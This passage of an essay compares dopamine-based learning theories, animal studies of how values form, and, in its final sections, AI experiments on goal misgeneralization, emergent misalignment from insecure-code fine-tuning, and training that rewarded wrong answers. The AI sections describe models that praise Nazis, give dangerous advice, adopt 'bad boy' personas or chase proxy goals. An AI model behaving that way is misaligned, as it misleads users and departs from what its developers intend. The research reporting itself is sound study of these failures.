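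The absence of a dopamine burst that moves gradually from reward to cue counts against only some TD models. Others include an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent states that lets one error adjust several earlier estimates at once. These models predict that the dopamine response will appear at the cue without traveling there. *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens* describes an earlier experiment that found this pattern in rats, with a one-second interval between cue and reward. Another group has reported a gradual shift in mice. Researchers therefore need to settle which TD model they are testing before the presence or absence of a shift can decide between the two accounts.

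Uchida's own evidence concerns the difference V(next) − V(now), which all TD models share. In a 2020 experiment, his group had mice run toward a reward in virtual reality and suddenly teleported them closer to it or farther away. Dopamine rose briefly after forward jumps and fell briefly after backward ones, so it followed the change in expected reward. Jeong and colleagues claimed that ANCCR reproduces this result, but Uchida's group examined the signals from the Jeong group's code and found that they did not match. Uchida also points out that when a reward is missing, dopamine dips more after a cue that signaled a 90 percent chance of reward than after one that signaled a 10 percent chance. For a reward of 1, the TD errors are −0.9 and −0.1. ANCCR needs extra, untested assumptions to produce the same pattern.

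Qian and colleagues later compared unannounced rewards with extra rewards announced by a different cue. The original cue precedes the same share of all rewards either way, so a simple backward learner should weaken the link between that cue and the reward equally in both conditions. Qian and colleagues found that the unannounced rewards weakened it more, which suggests forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat the two cues as interchangeable. Every reward in the second condition would then follow "a cue", and the link would survive. The reply is plausible, but it shows that ANCCR's defenders can add assumptions just as TD's defenders can.

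More recent findings have strengthened both sides. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained two groups of 19 thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a tone, with one minute between trials for one group and ten for the other. The first group learned after about 94 trials and the second after about 9, so both needed roughly an hour and a half of training. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. ANCCR explains this proportional relationship naturally. TD can reproduce it by making the learning rate proportional to the time between rewards, but the TD equation doesn't require this. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, propose a third account, in which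 behavior depends on how much information a cue gives about when the reward will come.

*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports work by Uchida's group on how the brain could calculate the temporal-difference (TD) error. The researchers paired an odor with direct stimulation of dopamine fibers in mice, instead of with water. D1 medium spiny neurons in the striatum came to respond to the odor, and stimulating them produced a burst in the dopamine neurons followed by a delayed inhibition. Because the inhibition is delayed, it subtracts the earlier value from the current one. For example, if striatal activity, which represents the predicted value V, runs 0, 0, 1, 1 over four moments, subtracting a copy that arrives one moment late leaves 0, 0, 1, 0. The dopamine neurons responded similarly in untrained mice, so the circuit seems to be built in.

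This is the best evidence yet for the TD reading at Marr's implementational level, though the work is a preprint. Kauê Costa, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, noted that the researchers measured facial expressions and didn't show that the stimulation changes what mice choose. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, says the results don't entirely rule it out, because it also compares the present state with the previous one. Most of the strongest evidence here comes from the two laboratories that defend the rival theories.

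### Two predictions of the same reward

Dopamine in the striatum often climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it knows is there, which is awkward for the standard theory because a fully predicted reward should produce no error. One proposed explanation gives the brain two estimates. TD learning slowly builds a stored, or cached, value for each place. A second system infers values quickly from a map of the surroundings. The brain then uses the inferred value to train the cached one:

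δ = r + γV_mix(next) − V_cached(now)

V_mix combines the inferred and cached values, which the simulations weight equally. Suppose the cached values are still 0, γ is 0.9, and the inferred values of the next three places on the way to a reward are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The errors then ramp up from about 0.36 to 0.41 to 0.45. This ramp should fade as the cached values catch up. In mice running back and forth on a track, the ramps faded over long training and returned when the rewards changed. Silencing the path from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons would test the explanation directly, because it should abolish the ramps.

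If the explanation is right, it preserves the TD reading but weakens Pober's theory. The brain would hold two predictions of the same reward, and they can differ. For the thirsty monkey, the cached value of the light could still be 1 while the inferred value had fallen to 0. Only the inferred value matches what we would say the monkey wants, and it comes from the system that plans with a model of the world rather than from the TD rule.

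### Different neurons, different jobs

Dopamine neurons differ in what they signal. Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens because earlier work suggested that only some dopamine systems signal prediction errors. One study they cite describes dopamine neurons that reach the rear of the striatum and reinforce the avoidance of threats. Even among neurons that signal errors, some reflect more optimistic predictions than others.

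Kutlu (2022) found that new and neutral stimuli released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core of mice, and that the response faded as the mice got used to them. Increasing or suppressing this dopamine release during this period changed how well the mice later learned what the stimulus predicted. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented a cue after the reward instead of before it. Animals still learned about the cue, and silencing dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue prevented this learning. Seitz and colleagues concluded that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal and not a signal of value.

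These results are a more direct problem for the reward theory than ANCCR is. If a reward is whatever triggers dopamine-based learning, then a mouse that hears an unfamiliar tone desires the tone. A defender could say that the mouse is curious, or reserve the word "reward" for one kind of dopamine signal. But if different dopamine neurons do different jobs, Schroeder's natural kind begins to look like several kinds under one name, as jade is two different minerals.

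It is also unclear whether the dopamine burst at a cue moves an animal to act, as Pober's timing argument might suggest. When Weixing Pan and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons directly, stimulation at the time of reward could make animals seek reward, but stimulation in place of a cue did not. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on animals that lick in anticipation of a reward. Pober needs only the prediction to cause action, so he could accept Pan's result if the prediction does so by some means other than the burst.

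### What would fail with the TD reading

If dopamine turned out to signal causes, as ANCCR proposes, and not TD errors, Arpaly and Schroeder would have to revise their account of where desires are in the brain. They would also have to change their definition of desire, because ANCCR treats punishments as events whose causes are worth learning, and nobody would say that a mouse desires a shock. Pober is less exposed because he leaves the brain tissue out of his theory until neuroscientists settle the question. He says that, to his knowledge, nobody disputes that brains process and predict reward. ANCCR does include predictions, but the brain would derive them from memories of past rewards, so his "expected reward stream" would not be a running value estimate (V).

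The critic proposal would lose its main evidence about people. Engineers could still use it, since they can build an AI with a critic whether or not the brain has one. Haas's view would be affected least, because it requires only that reinforcement learning be a useful framework for thinking about how minds choose. Butlin's claims about artificial agents don't depend on neurons.

Neither outcome would show what animals or machines come to want. ANCCR takes "innately meaningful" stimuli, such as sugar, as given, just as the TD equation takes the reward r as given. The Princeton neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value.

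## Animals and people with the same dopamine system and different values

Researchers can compare what two animals want without knowing how either brain determines reward. If a shared learning rule does not determine values, some animals should learn in the same way but want different things. A single animal's wants should also change with its body or social surroundings while its way of learning stays the same. Testing this fully requires measuring both what an animal wants and how it learns, but most of the relevant studies measured only what it wants.

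### Voles that bond and voles that don't

Prairie voles, small North American rodents, form lasting pairs and raise their young together. Fewer than 5 percent of mammal species live in such pairs. Meadow voles are closely related and look similar, but they live alone and mate with several partners. Researchers measure this difference with a partner preference test, in which a male spends a day with a female and can then move freely among three connected chambers, with his partner tethered in one and an unfamiliar female in another. A male prairie vole mostly huddles beside his partner, while a male meadow vole spends little time beside either female.

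Both vole species have the D2 receptor, one of the proteins through which neurons respond to dopamine, in broadly the same places. But prairie voles have far more V1a receptors, which respond to the hormone vasopressin, in the ventral pallidum, a deep forebrain structure on the dopamine reward pathway. The V1a receptor's gene is more than 99 percent identical across vole species, but the DNA that regulates it differs, and so does the pattern of receptors in the brain.

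Lim, Wang and colleagues (2004), in *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species*, tested whether this one difference matters. They used a virus to deliver the prairie vole gene to the ventral pallidum of 16 male meadow voles, and gave 15 others a virus carrying an irrelevant bacterial gene. The injections missed the target in nine animals, which became a second control group. In the 11 males that received the gene in the right place, receptor levels rose about threefold, to roughly those of a prairie vole.

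All 11 then spent more time huddling with their partner than with the stranger, compared with 12 of the 20 controls. If the treated males had preferred their partners only as often as the controls did, all 11 would have done so in about one experiment in 275. The treated males didn't spend more time with strangers than the controls did, so the gene hadn't simply made them more sociable. It also didn't make them behave like prairie vole fathers. In a smaller test with pups, they approached sooner and stayed nearer than the controls, but didn't lick, groom or huddle with the pups any more.

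Two weeks after repeating the test, Lim and colleagues gave the same animals a drug that blocks D2 receptors before pairing them again. The treated males no longer preferred their partners, so the new preference depended on the dopamine system that meadow voles already had. The same dose also prevents bonding in prairie voles.

Lim and colleagues suggest that mating is rewarding to both species, but that only a male with enough V1a receptors in the ventral forebrain links the reward to his partner's scent. The learner that adds up separate predictions for a light and a tone can illustrate this. Suppose mating brings a reward of 1 and comes with two cues, the presence of a female and her individual scent. One male learns about both cues equally fast, and the other learns nothing about the scent.

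| Learner | Value of any female | Value of partner's scent | Prediction for partner | Prediction for stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns about both cues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ignores the scent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both males have the same reward and correct their predictions in the same way, but only the first has a reason to prefer his partner. On this account, the gene changed what the animal could learn to associate with the reward. The receptor might instead make a familiar partner's company rewarding in itself, which would change the reward function. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

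According to the review *Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species*, male prairie voles lost their partner preference completely when researchers reduced V1a receptors in the ventral pallidum. Monogamous California mice and marmosets also have more of these receptors in the ventral forebrain than their promiscuous relatives. But another review, *Individual Differences in Social Behavior and Cortical Vasopressin Receptor*, concludes that the mechanism doesn't seem to be general, so we can't assume it explains human attachment.

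### When a receptor turns out to be dispensable

The case for oxytocin once looked about as strong as the case for vasopressin, a closely related hormone. Prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in reward areas than promiscuous montane voles do. Giving voles oxytocin could make them form a partner preference without mating, and drugs that block its receptor kept them from forming one.

Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to breed three lines of prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptor. A radioactive tracer that normally binds to the receptor did not bind in these voles. They housed each animal for seven days with a normal vole of the opposite sex. In all three lines, both males and females huddled more with their partners than with strangers. The result held in two kinds of test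 chamber and across three laboratories. Mutant mothers also nursed some of their pups, whereas mice that lack the receptor lose all their pups because they can't release milk. However, fewer of the mutant voles' litters survived to weaning, and the pups weighed less.

Berendzen and colleagues offer several explanations for the conflict with the drug studies. The drugs may also have acted on other receptors. An animal that never had the oxytocin receptor may develop a substitute, while an adult given a drug has no time to do so. The team found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin, but couldn't rule out subtler compensation.

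Further work shows that the receptor still matters. Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, recorded neural activity in the nucleus accumbens of normal and mutant voles, with 8 to 11 animals in each group. Mutant females spent less time than normal females investigating a new male, and their neurons responded less when they sniffed him. After several days with him, their responses resembled those of normal females. Mutant males were friendlier to new females than normal males were, and none attacked them. Mutants of both sexes do form a partner preference, but more slowly.

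The oxytocin results give reason to be cautious about inferring values from where receptors are in the brain. The vole species differ in where they have oxytocin receptors, and the receptor affects how a bond develops, but prairie voles can bond without it. The vasopressin experiment is stronger evidence because it changed one receptor in adult animals and produced the partner preference.

Neither experiment shows that the two species learn by the same rule. Their D2 receptors look alike, but *Comparative neurotranscriptomics reveal widespread species differences associated with bonding* found that the vast majority of the genes it examined were active at different levels in prairie and meadow voles that had never mated. Few bonding studies have examined the dopamine neurons themselves. In *Corticotropin-releasing factor and GABA in the ventral tegmental area modulate partner preference*,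 Gossman, Lowe and colleagues (2024) identified only one earlier experiment on how the ventral tegmental area, where many of these neurons are, regulates bonding.

A fruit fly that smells an odor while it gets sugar will later approach that odor. Dopamine neurons carry the reward signal, and if experimenters switch on the right ones while the fly smells an odor, it learns to approach that odor without any sugar. Other dopamine neurons teach it to avoid odors that come with an electric shock. Flies and voles both use dopamine to learn what leads to reward, but flies don't form bonds with their mates. Researchers haven't established that fly neurons calculate a TD error, as monkey neurons seem to, so the comparison shows that animals with very different lives can learn from reward through dopamine, but not that they all use exactly the same rule.

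### The same rat, short of salt

Two species differ in thousands of ways, but researchers can study a much smaller difference by altering the state of one animal's body. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains that salt is unusually well suited to this because laboratory food contains plenty of sodium. An adult rat has almost never been short of it, so experimenters can create a need the animal has never felt.

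In the experiment that Pope discussed with Filan, a metal lever slid briefly into the cage to signal a squirt of very salty water. The rats had learned to avoid the lever, but the first time they saw it after the researchers had depleted their sodium, they jumped at it and gnawed it.

*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* shows how dopamine neurons respond to the salt itself. When rats with enough sodium tasted a salty solution, dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area became less active than at rest, as they do when an expected reward fails to arrive. After sodium depletion, the rats licked the same solution eagerly, and it produced larger peaks in activity than the researchers had previously seen for sugar. Another study found that sodium depletion did not change the neurons' baseline activity.

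A reward equal to the reduction in distance from a setpoint can explain this reversal. Suppose each squirt gives a rat one unit of sodium. If the rat already has the right amount, the squirt moves it from a distance of 0 to 1, so the reward is −1. If it is three units short, the distance falls from 3 to 2, so the reward is +1. The learning rule is the same in both cases, but the reward changes sign. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* reports a simulation that adds this kind of drive to an otherwise traditional reinforcement learner and reproduces how the effect of a salty taste depends on the body's need for sodium.

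However, the changed reward doesn't explain why the rats went to the lever. A TD learner trained on the lever before the shortage gives it a value of −1. With a learning rate of one half, one rewarding squirt raises that value to 0 and a second raises it to 0.5. The rats went to the lever before any such squirt. Their brains must have combined what the lever predicted with what the body now needed, and the TD rule alone has no step that does this.

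The experiment therefore supports the view that values can change without a change in the learning rule. But it also shows that some wants don't come from the stored estimates the rule produces, and salt hunger, like thirst, is only temporary.

### Monkeys with peaceable companions

Changing an animal's companions can have longer-lasting effects. Stumptail macaques often reconcile after a fight, meaning that the former opponents soon come together in a friendly way, but rhesus macaques rarely do. *Comparison of the reconciliation behavior of stumptail and rhesus macaques* (de Waal and Ren, 1988) compared 670 pairs of stumptail opponents with 573 pairs of rhesus opponents. In the stumptails' most characteristic gesture, one animal, usually the subordinate, presents its hindquarters and the other clasps them. The stumptails reconciled at a high rate in every kind of relationship, and de Waal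 and Ren couldn't show that the rate depended on how close the two animals were.

de Waal and Johanowicz (1993), in *Modification of reconciliation behavior through social experience*, then housed young rhesus monkeys with young stumptails for five months. A control group of rhesus monkeys, matched for age and sex, went through the same procedure without the stumptails. The share of fights that ended in reconciliation tripled among the rhesus monkeys that had lived with stumptails. It rose gradually over the five months, and it stayed high after the researchers took the stumptails away and watched the rhesus monkeys among their own kind.

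These monkeys and their controls were the same species but lived in different environments. Nobody measured how the monkeys learned, but five months with gentler companions is unlikely to have changed their neurons' learning rule. The two groups probably also began with similar reward functions, since they were matched in age and sex as well as species.

It is harder to say whether the monkeys' values changed. They may have come to care about peace with an opponent, or they may have wanted calm company all along and learned from the stumptails that reconciling is a good way to get it. In the formula for V, the second possibility changes the probabilities, P, but not the rewards, r. The effect was fairly specific, since grooming and aggression declined over time while reconciliation increased, but this doesn't settle which account is right. The result also bears on Byrnes's expectation that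 habits from a childhood environment fade once the environment changes, because the monkeys' habit lasted, at least for a time, after the stumptails were gone. Byrnes could answer that the old companions who remained had learned the habit too, so the monkeys were still living with others that reconciled often.

### What twin studies measure

Researchers cannot raise children among gentler apes for five months, so the evidence about people is less direct. Much of it comes from twin studies. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, any extra similarity between identical twins must come from their genes.

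The simplest calculation uses two correlations, one for identical pairs (r₁) and one for fraternal pairs (r₂):

genes = 2 × (r₁ − r₂)

shared upbringing = 2 × r₂ − r₁

individual experience = 1 − r₁

For example, suppose researchers ask twins how much they value tradition, and the answers correlate at 0.45 for identical pairs and 0.25 for fraternal pairs. Then genes account for 40 percent of the differences between people, shared upbringing for 5 percent, and individual experience for 55 percent. The 40 percent is the heritability, the share of the variation in a trait, in a particular population, that is associated with genetic differences. "Individual experience" covers everything that makes twins in one family different, including errors in the questionnaire.

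In twin studies, the estimated influence of genes and upbringing varies with the trait. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues pooled fifty years of twin studies on thousands of traits and found that, on average, genes accounted for 49 percent of the variation and shared upbringing for 17 percent. In 1992 Lauren Keller and colleagues used twins who had grown up apart to study work values, such as how much someone cares about achievement or comfort in a job, and attributed about 40 percent of the variation to genes. When John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing analyzed American twins' opinions on political issues in 2005, genes accounted for about half of the variation and shared upbringing for about a tenth. For the party the twins identified with, upbringing accounted for about two fifths and genes for about a seventh, so families seem to pass on their party more effectively than their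 opinions.

A low figure for shared upbringing means that growing up in the same family does little to make twins alike in a trait. Parents may still influence the trait, since they may treat two children differently, or the same treatment may affect the children differently.

Heritability also changes with the environment, because it is the share of a trait's variance that comes from genetic differences. It is easy to misread as a measure of how much genes shape the trait. If genetic differences contribute 4 units of variance and environmental differences contribute 6, heritability is 40 percent. If a society gives its children more similar lives and halves the environmental variance, heritability rises to 4/7, or 57 percent, without any change in anyone's genes.

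Vogel, Patisaul and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Variation in Social Behaviours of Male Lab-reared Prairie voles*, found that males raised under controlled conditions varied considerably in how strongly they preferred their partners. This variation was not heritable and was only weakly linked to the density of V1a receptors. Yet adding the gene for that receptor to meadow voles produced a partner preference. So genes can help explain why one species bonds and another doesn't, while explaining almost none of the differences within a species.

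Some of what twin studies count as genetic also operates through the environment. If a child's inborn sociability leads her to seek out friends who shape her values, twin studies count the friends' influence as genetic. The assumption of equal upbringings is also open to doubt, because people may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. The calculations divide differences between people by source, without involving a learning rule or examining how a gene or an experience had its effect.

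### What surveys across countries add

Twin studies usually take place within one country, so they can't detect the influence of anything everyone there shares, but surveys across countries can. The best-known surveys are based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who asks people how important they find broad aims such as helping those close to them, following tradition, or having power over others.

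In 2011 Ronald Fischer and Schwartz compared three sets of such data, covering 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with independence, close relationships and competence. Only values about conformity fit the pattern one would expect if a culture gave its members a shared outlook that differed from its neighbors'.

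The agreement across countries could come from similar innate rewards, or from the fact that all societies raise children in families, depend on cooperation and reward skill. A survey can't separate these explanations, because neither genes nor the needs of social life differ enough between countries. Broad questions also hide differences in values, since two people can both rate loyalty highly while one means loyalty to a clan and the other to a profession.

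### Miller's argument from heritability

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used findings like these to argue against shard theory. He read the theory, which posits a few crude innate rewards, as a version of the "blank slate" view that people are born with few psychological differences or predispositions, and argued that three findings count against it.

First, he argued that human values are heritable. If people all had the same simple reward circuits and built everything else from experience, genetic differences should matter little. Second, he thought shard theory implied that genes shape the brain mainly before birth and that experience then takes over, so heritability should fall as people grow up, but for behavioral traits it tends to rise. Third, brain-imaging studies have found genetic influence on structure and function throughout the brain, including the cortex, which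 shard theory describes as starting out mostly random.

Miller also rejected the claim that the genome can't locate learned concepts such as death inside the brain. He argued that it doesn't have to, because gene variants produce slightly different bodies and brains, and the variants that produce better-working ones spread. He said the reasoning he attributed to shard theory would also imply that genes couldn't build a spine or a retina, because no gene can scan a finished one.

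Pope answered that he was surprised to see shard theory described as a blank slate theory. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said shard theory is about how genes can affect values and doesn't predict a particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. He compared its argument to using the constraints of chemistry to help work out how a cell functions, when we already know that it does.

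Turner also distinguished heritable traits from traits that genes specify directly. Mathematical ability seems to be heritable, but he doubted that the genome contains mathematics, since our ancestors had little need of it. Genes might instead affect how fast certain brain regions learn, or how neurons connect before learning starts. Similar effects could make political attitudes heritable without any gene for being a Democrat.

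He accepted much of what Miller said about evolution. He wrote that selection can favor genes that produce minds that care more about their own group, but he still denied that genes could build a detector for thoughts of death. Another participant pointed out that Miller had answered a claim about development as if it were a claim about evolution. Babies are born with a blink reflex but no abstract fear of death or desire for dollar bills, so the question is what process leads from genes to these later motives.

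Byrnes, whose account of the brain was a major source for shard theory, suggested why heritability rises with age. He thinks people differ genetically in their innate reward functions, and that each person gradually finds the way of life that suits theirs. He gave the example of Alice, whose reward function would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her. If she never hears such ideas as a child, she won't be an authoritarian child. By adulthood she will have met many people and read many things, so she is much more likely to have come across authoritarian ideas. Genetic differences would therefore show up more clearly as people gain experience. He said he didn't know what kind of reward function would have this effect on Alice.

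Byrnes pointed out that shard theory's claim about the cortex covers only local wiring, and that the innate connections between areas bias each one toward learning certain patterns. Engineers build image-recognition networks in much the same way, with a fixed arrangement of layers and initially random connection strengths. He also objected to calling the innate reward circuitry "crude". He estimated that describing it might take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes might take millions or billions. Nobody has a gene for liking the Charles River, but genes may well influence a person's sense of beauty, and having a first kiss on its banks would probably make someone like it more.

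Miller, not fully persuaded, objected that "learned" is often a misleading label for traits that develop reliably from the genome and stable features of the environment. Lungs grow properly only in air with the right gases, but nobody says that lungs learn their structure from the atmosphere. He also cited jumping spiders, which have extra eyes that watch for predators from behind. Their bodies, he said, embody a fear of death, though the spiders have no concept of it. Turner replied that the success of such adaptations doesn't show how evolution achieves them. He argued that we notice the dangers animals have evolved to avoid, but might never notice the ones evolution had no way to equip them against.

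Miller's evidence counts against any version of shard theory in which everyone has the same reward circuits and learning machinery, but not against the version Pope and Turner defended, which accepts heritable differences. But their defense is a problem for anyone who treats people as a population with one learning system and many values. If genes affect political attitudes by changing how fast parts of the brain learn, then people differ in how they learn as well as in what they find rewarding, and twin studies can't separate these two kinds of difference.

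### Was the learning rule constant?

The studies differ in what they varied and in how much they checked about learning:

| Comparison | What differed | Evidence about the learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Prairie and meadow voles | Species, and the activity of most genes examined | Similar D2 receptors; no test of the learning rule |
| Meadow voles with and without the added gene | One receptor in one brain area | The new preference needed D2 receptors, as in prairie voles |
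| Prairie voles with and without oxytocin receptors | One receptor throughout the body | Recordings from the nucleus accumbens, but not of prediction errors |
| Rats with and without enough sodium | Bodily state | Dopamine responses to salt reversed; baseline activity unchanged |
| Rhesus monkeys with and without stumptails | Companions | None, but matched groups of one species |
| Twins | Genes and individual experience | None |
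| People in different countries | Culture, and much else | None |

Only the salt research recorded dopamine neurons, and even there nobody tested whether their response to salt followed the full TD equation. In the other cases, a shared learning rule is an assumption, and it is much safer in some than in others. Controlled experiments begin with animals of the same kind, so both groups should share a learning rule unless the treatment alters it. Company is unlikely to alter it, but an extra receptor in a reward area might, because it could change which signals strengthen connections between neurons. The assumption is weakest for comparisons between species, which differ in many genes, and between people whose genes may affect learning itself.

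Researchers could directly test the assumption that both vole species share a learning rule by recording dopamine neurons while the animals learn that a tone predicts food. If the neurons responded to expected, unexpected and missing food in the same way in both species, and the species then differed in whether they preferred their partners, researchers would have measured both a shared learning rule and a difference in values in the same animals.

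## Artificial learners with the same training rule and different values

Unlike with voles, researchers know in advance whether two machines share a learning rule, because engineers write the rule. Researchers can train two systems with identical code and change only what earns reward, what the systems encounter, or what they learned beforehand.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of the screen, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, rewarding them only for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. Once the agents were good at the game, the researchers put the coin in a random place in each level. The agents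 still dodged the hazards and ran to the end, but they generally ignored the coin.

The experiment is old and the networks were small, but the training method is close to what the dopamine match describes. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an actor-critic method, which in its usual form judges an action by adding up the TD errors that follow it:

A = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

λ (lambda) is a second fraction that makes later errors count for less. Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999 and λ to 0.95, so each error counts about 5 percent less than the one before. If A is positive, the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action and the critic raises its estimate.

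The reward function also matched what the designers intended, since it rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its reward function rewards.

The TD rule could not have corrected this during training, because the coin and the end wall always appeared together in the training levels. On those levels, a critic that gives a high value to being near the coin and ignores walls makes the same predictions and the same errors as one that gives that value to being near the end wall and ignores coins. The two learners that met a light and a tone together were in the same position. Which critic emerges depends on which feature is easier for the network to learn.

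The remedy was to change the environment. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test levels, and randomizing more levels helped more. A critic that ignores coins underestimates the coming reward when a coin appears mid-level, which gives the TD rule an error to correct. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also collected coins placed elsewhere.

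The problem can be hard to see from the score alone, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.1 percent of levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. Even that small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found similar results in other games. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it still went to that corner when they moved the cheese. It relied on location even when the cheese's position near the corner varied during training, unless the area was quite large. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Training had given it no reason to prefer color to shape, so the preference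 came from the way the network generalized.

A third game rewarded an agent for opening chests, which each required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It also tried to pick up the pictures of keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

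### An actor and a critic that disagree

The CoinRun agent's actor and critic also learned different things from the same experience. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and showing a coin made no detectable difference. They then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

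This result is awkward for theories that identify desire with part of the learning system. Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory implies that the agent wants the coin, because the coin triggers learning. Pober's theory implies that it wants to be at the wall, where the agent predicts the most reward. Its behavior suggests that it wants to go right. Someone who knew the learning rule and the reward function could have calculated every TD error in training without knowing which of the three the agent would pursue.

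### Insecure code and the reason for writing it

A language model learning to predict text assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's internal numbers, or weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. This training has no critic and no TD error. Developers later fine-tune the model by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples, which they can change without changing the procedure.

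In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a programming request with code that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. Afterward, the model behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

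They also trained models on two comparison sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither set produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. The second comparison is more informative because the models learned to write the same code by the same procedure, and only the context of the requests differed.

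Betley and colleagues suggested that code written on request can be explained without a malicious motive. A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that a programmer is honest. An honest programmer leaves a security hole without being asked 1 percent of the time, and a malicious one does so 90 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, one such hole raises the probability of malice from 1 percent to about 48 percent, and a second raises it to about 99 percent. If the customer asks for the hole and both kinds of programmer comply 90 percent of the time, the probability stays at 1 percent. A model trained on human writing may have learned what sort of character writes what sort of code, although gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation.

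Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated these experiments and found that the legitimate context had not removed the problem completely. They asked each model eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times each, and had other models judge the answers. They then asked the same questions with a cue that resembled the training data. For the classroom examples, the cue was a note about preparing materials for a class. For models trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, it was an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code. With GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, the shares of misaligned answers were:

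| Training data | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | near 0 | near 0 |
| Insecure code for legitimate purposes | near 0 | 7.1% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The starting model mattered too. GPT-4o trained on the same classroom examples gave misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time, even with the cue.

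Dubiński and colleagues got a similar effect by training GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In all these cases the researchers varied the environment, which for a language model is the text it is given. This affected both whether bad behavior spread and where it appeared.

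### Rewarding wrong answers

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They built two automatic graders, one that rewarded accurate answers and one that rewarded inaccurate ones, and applied them to programming and to health, legal and car-maintenance advice. Like learners A and B at the fork in the path, the resulting models had the same training method but opposite rewards.

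The models rewarded for wrong answers became more misaligned on general questions as training went on. In their written reasoning, some took on other personas, including a "bad boy." The models also became less coherent, so the researchers evaluated earlier versions that still made sense.

A grade is a single number, so it carries far less information than a page of insecure code. Wang and colleagues infer that the model probably already had some representation of a bad character, which the reward made more active. In a comparison that supports this, the same training made a version of o3-mini that had never had safety training substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. The learning rule and the rewards were the same, so the difference came from what the models had learned before.

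### Changing only the instruction

If context affects what a model learns from an example, developers might be able to influence that learning by choosing the context. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added one sentence telling the model to do the unwanted thing to the training examples, left the answers unchanged, and removed the sentence afterward.

Their simplest example used math problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally picks up both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training, still often in capitals. When each began with "You always capitalize your responses", it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

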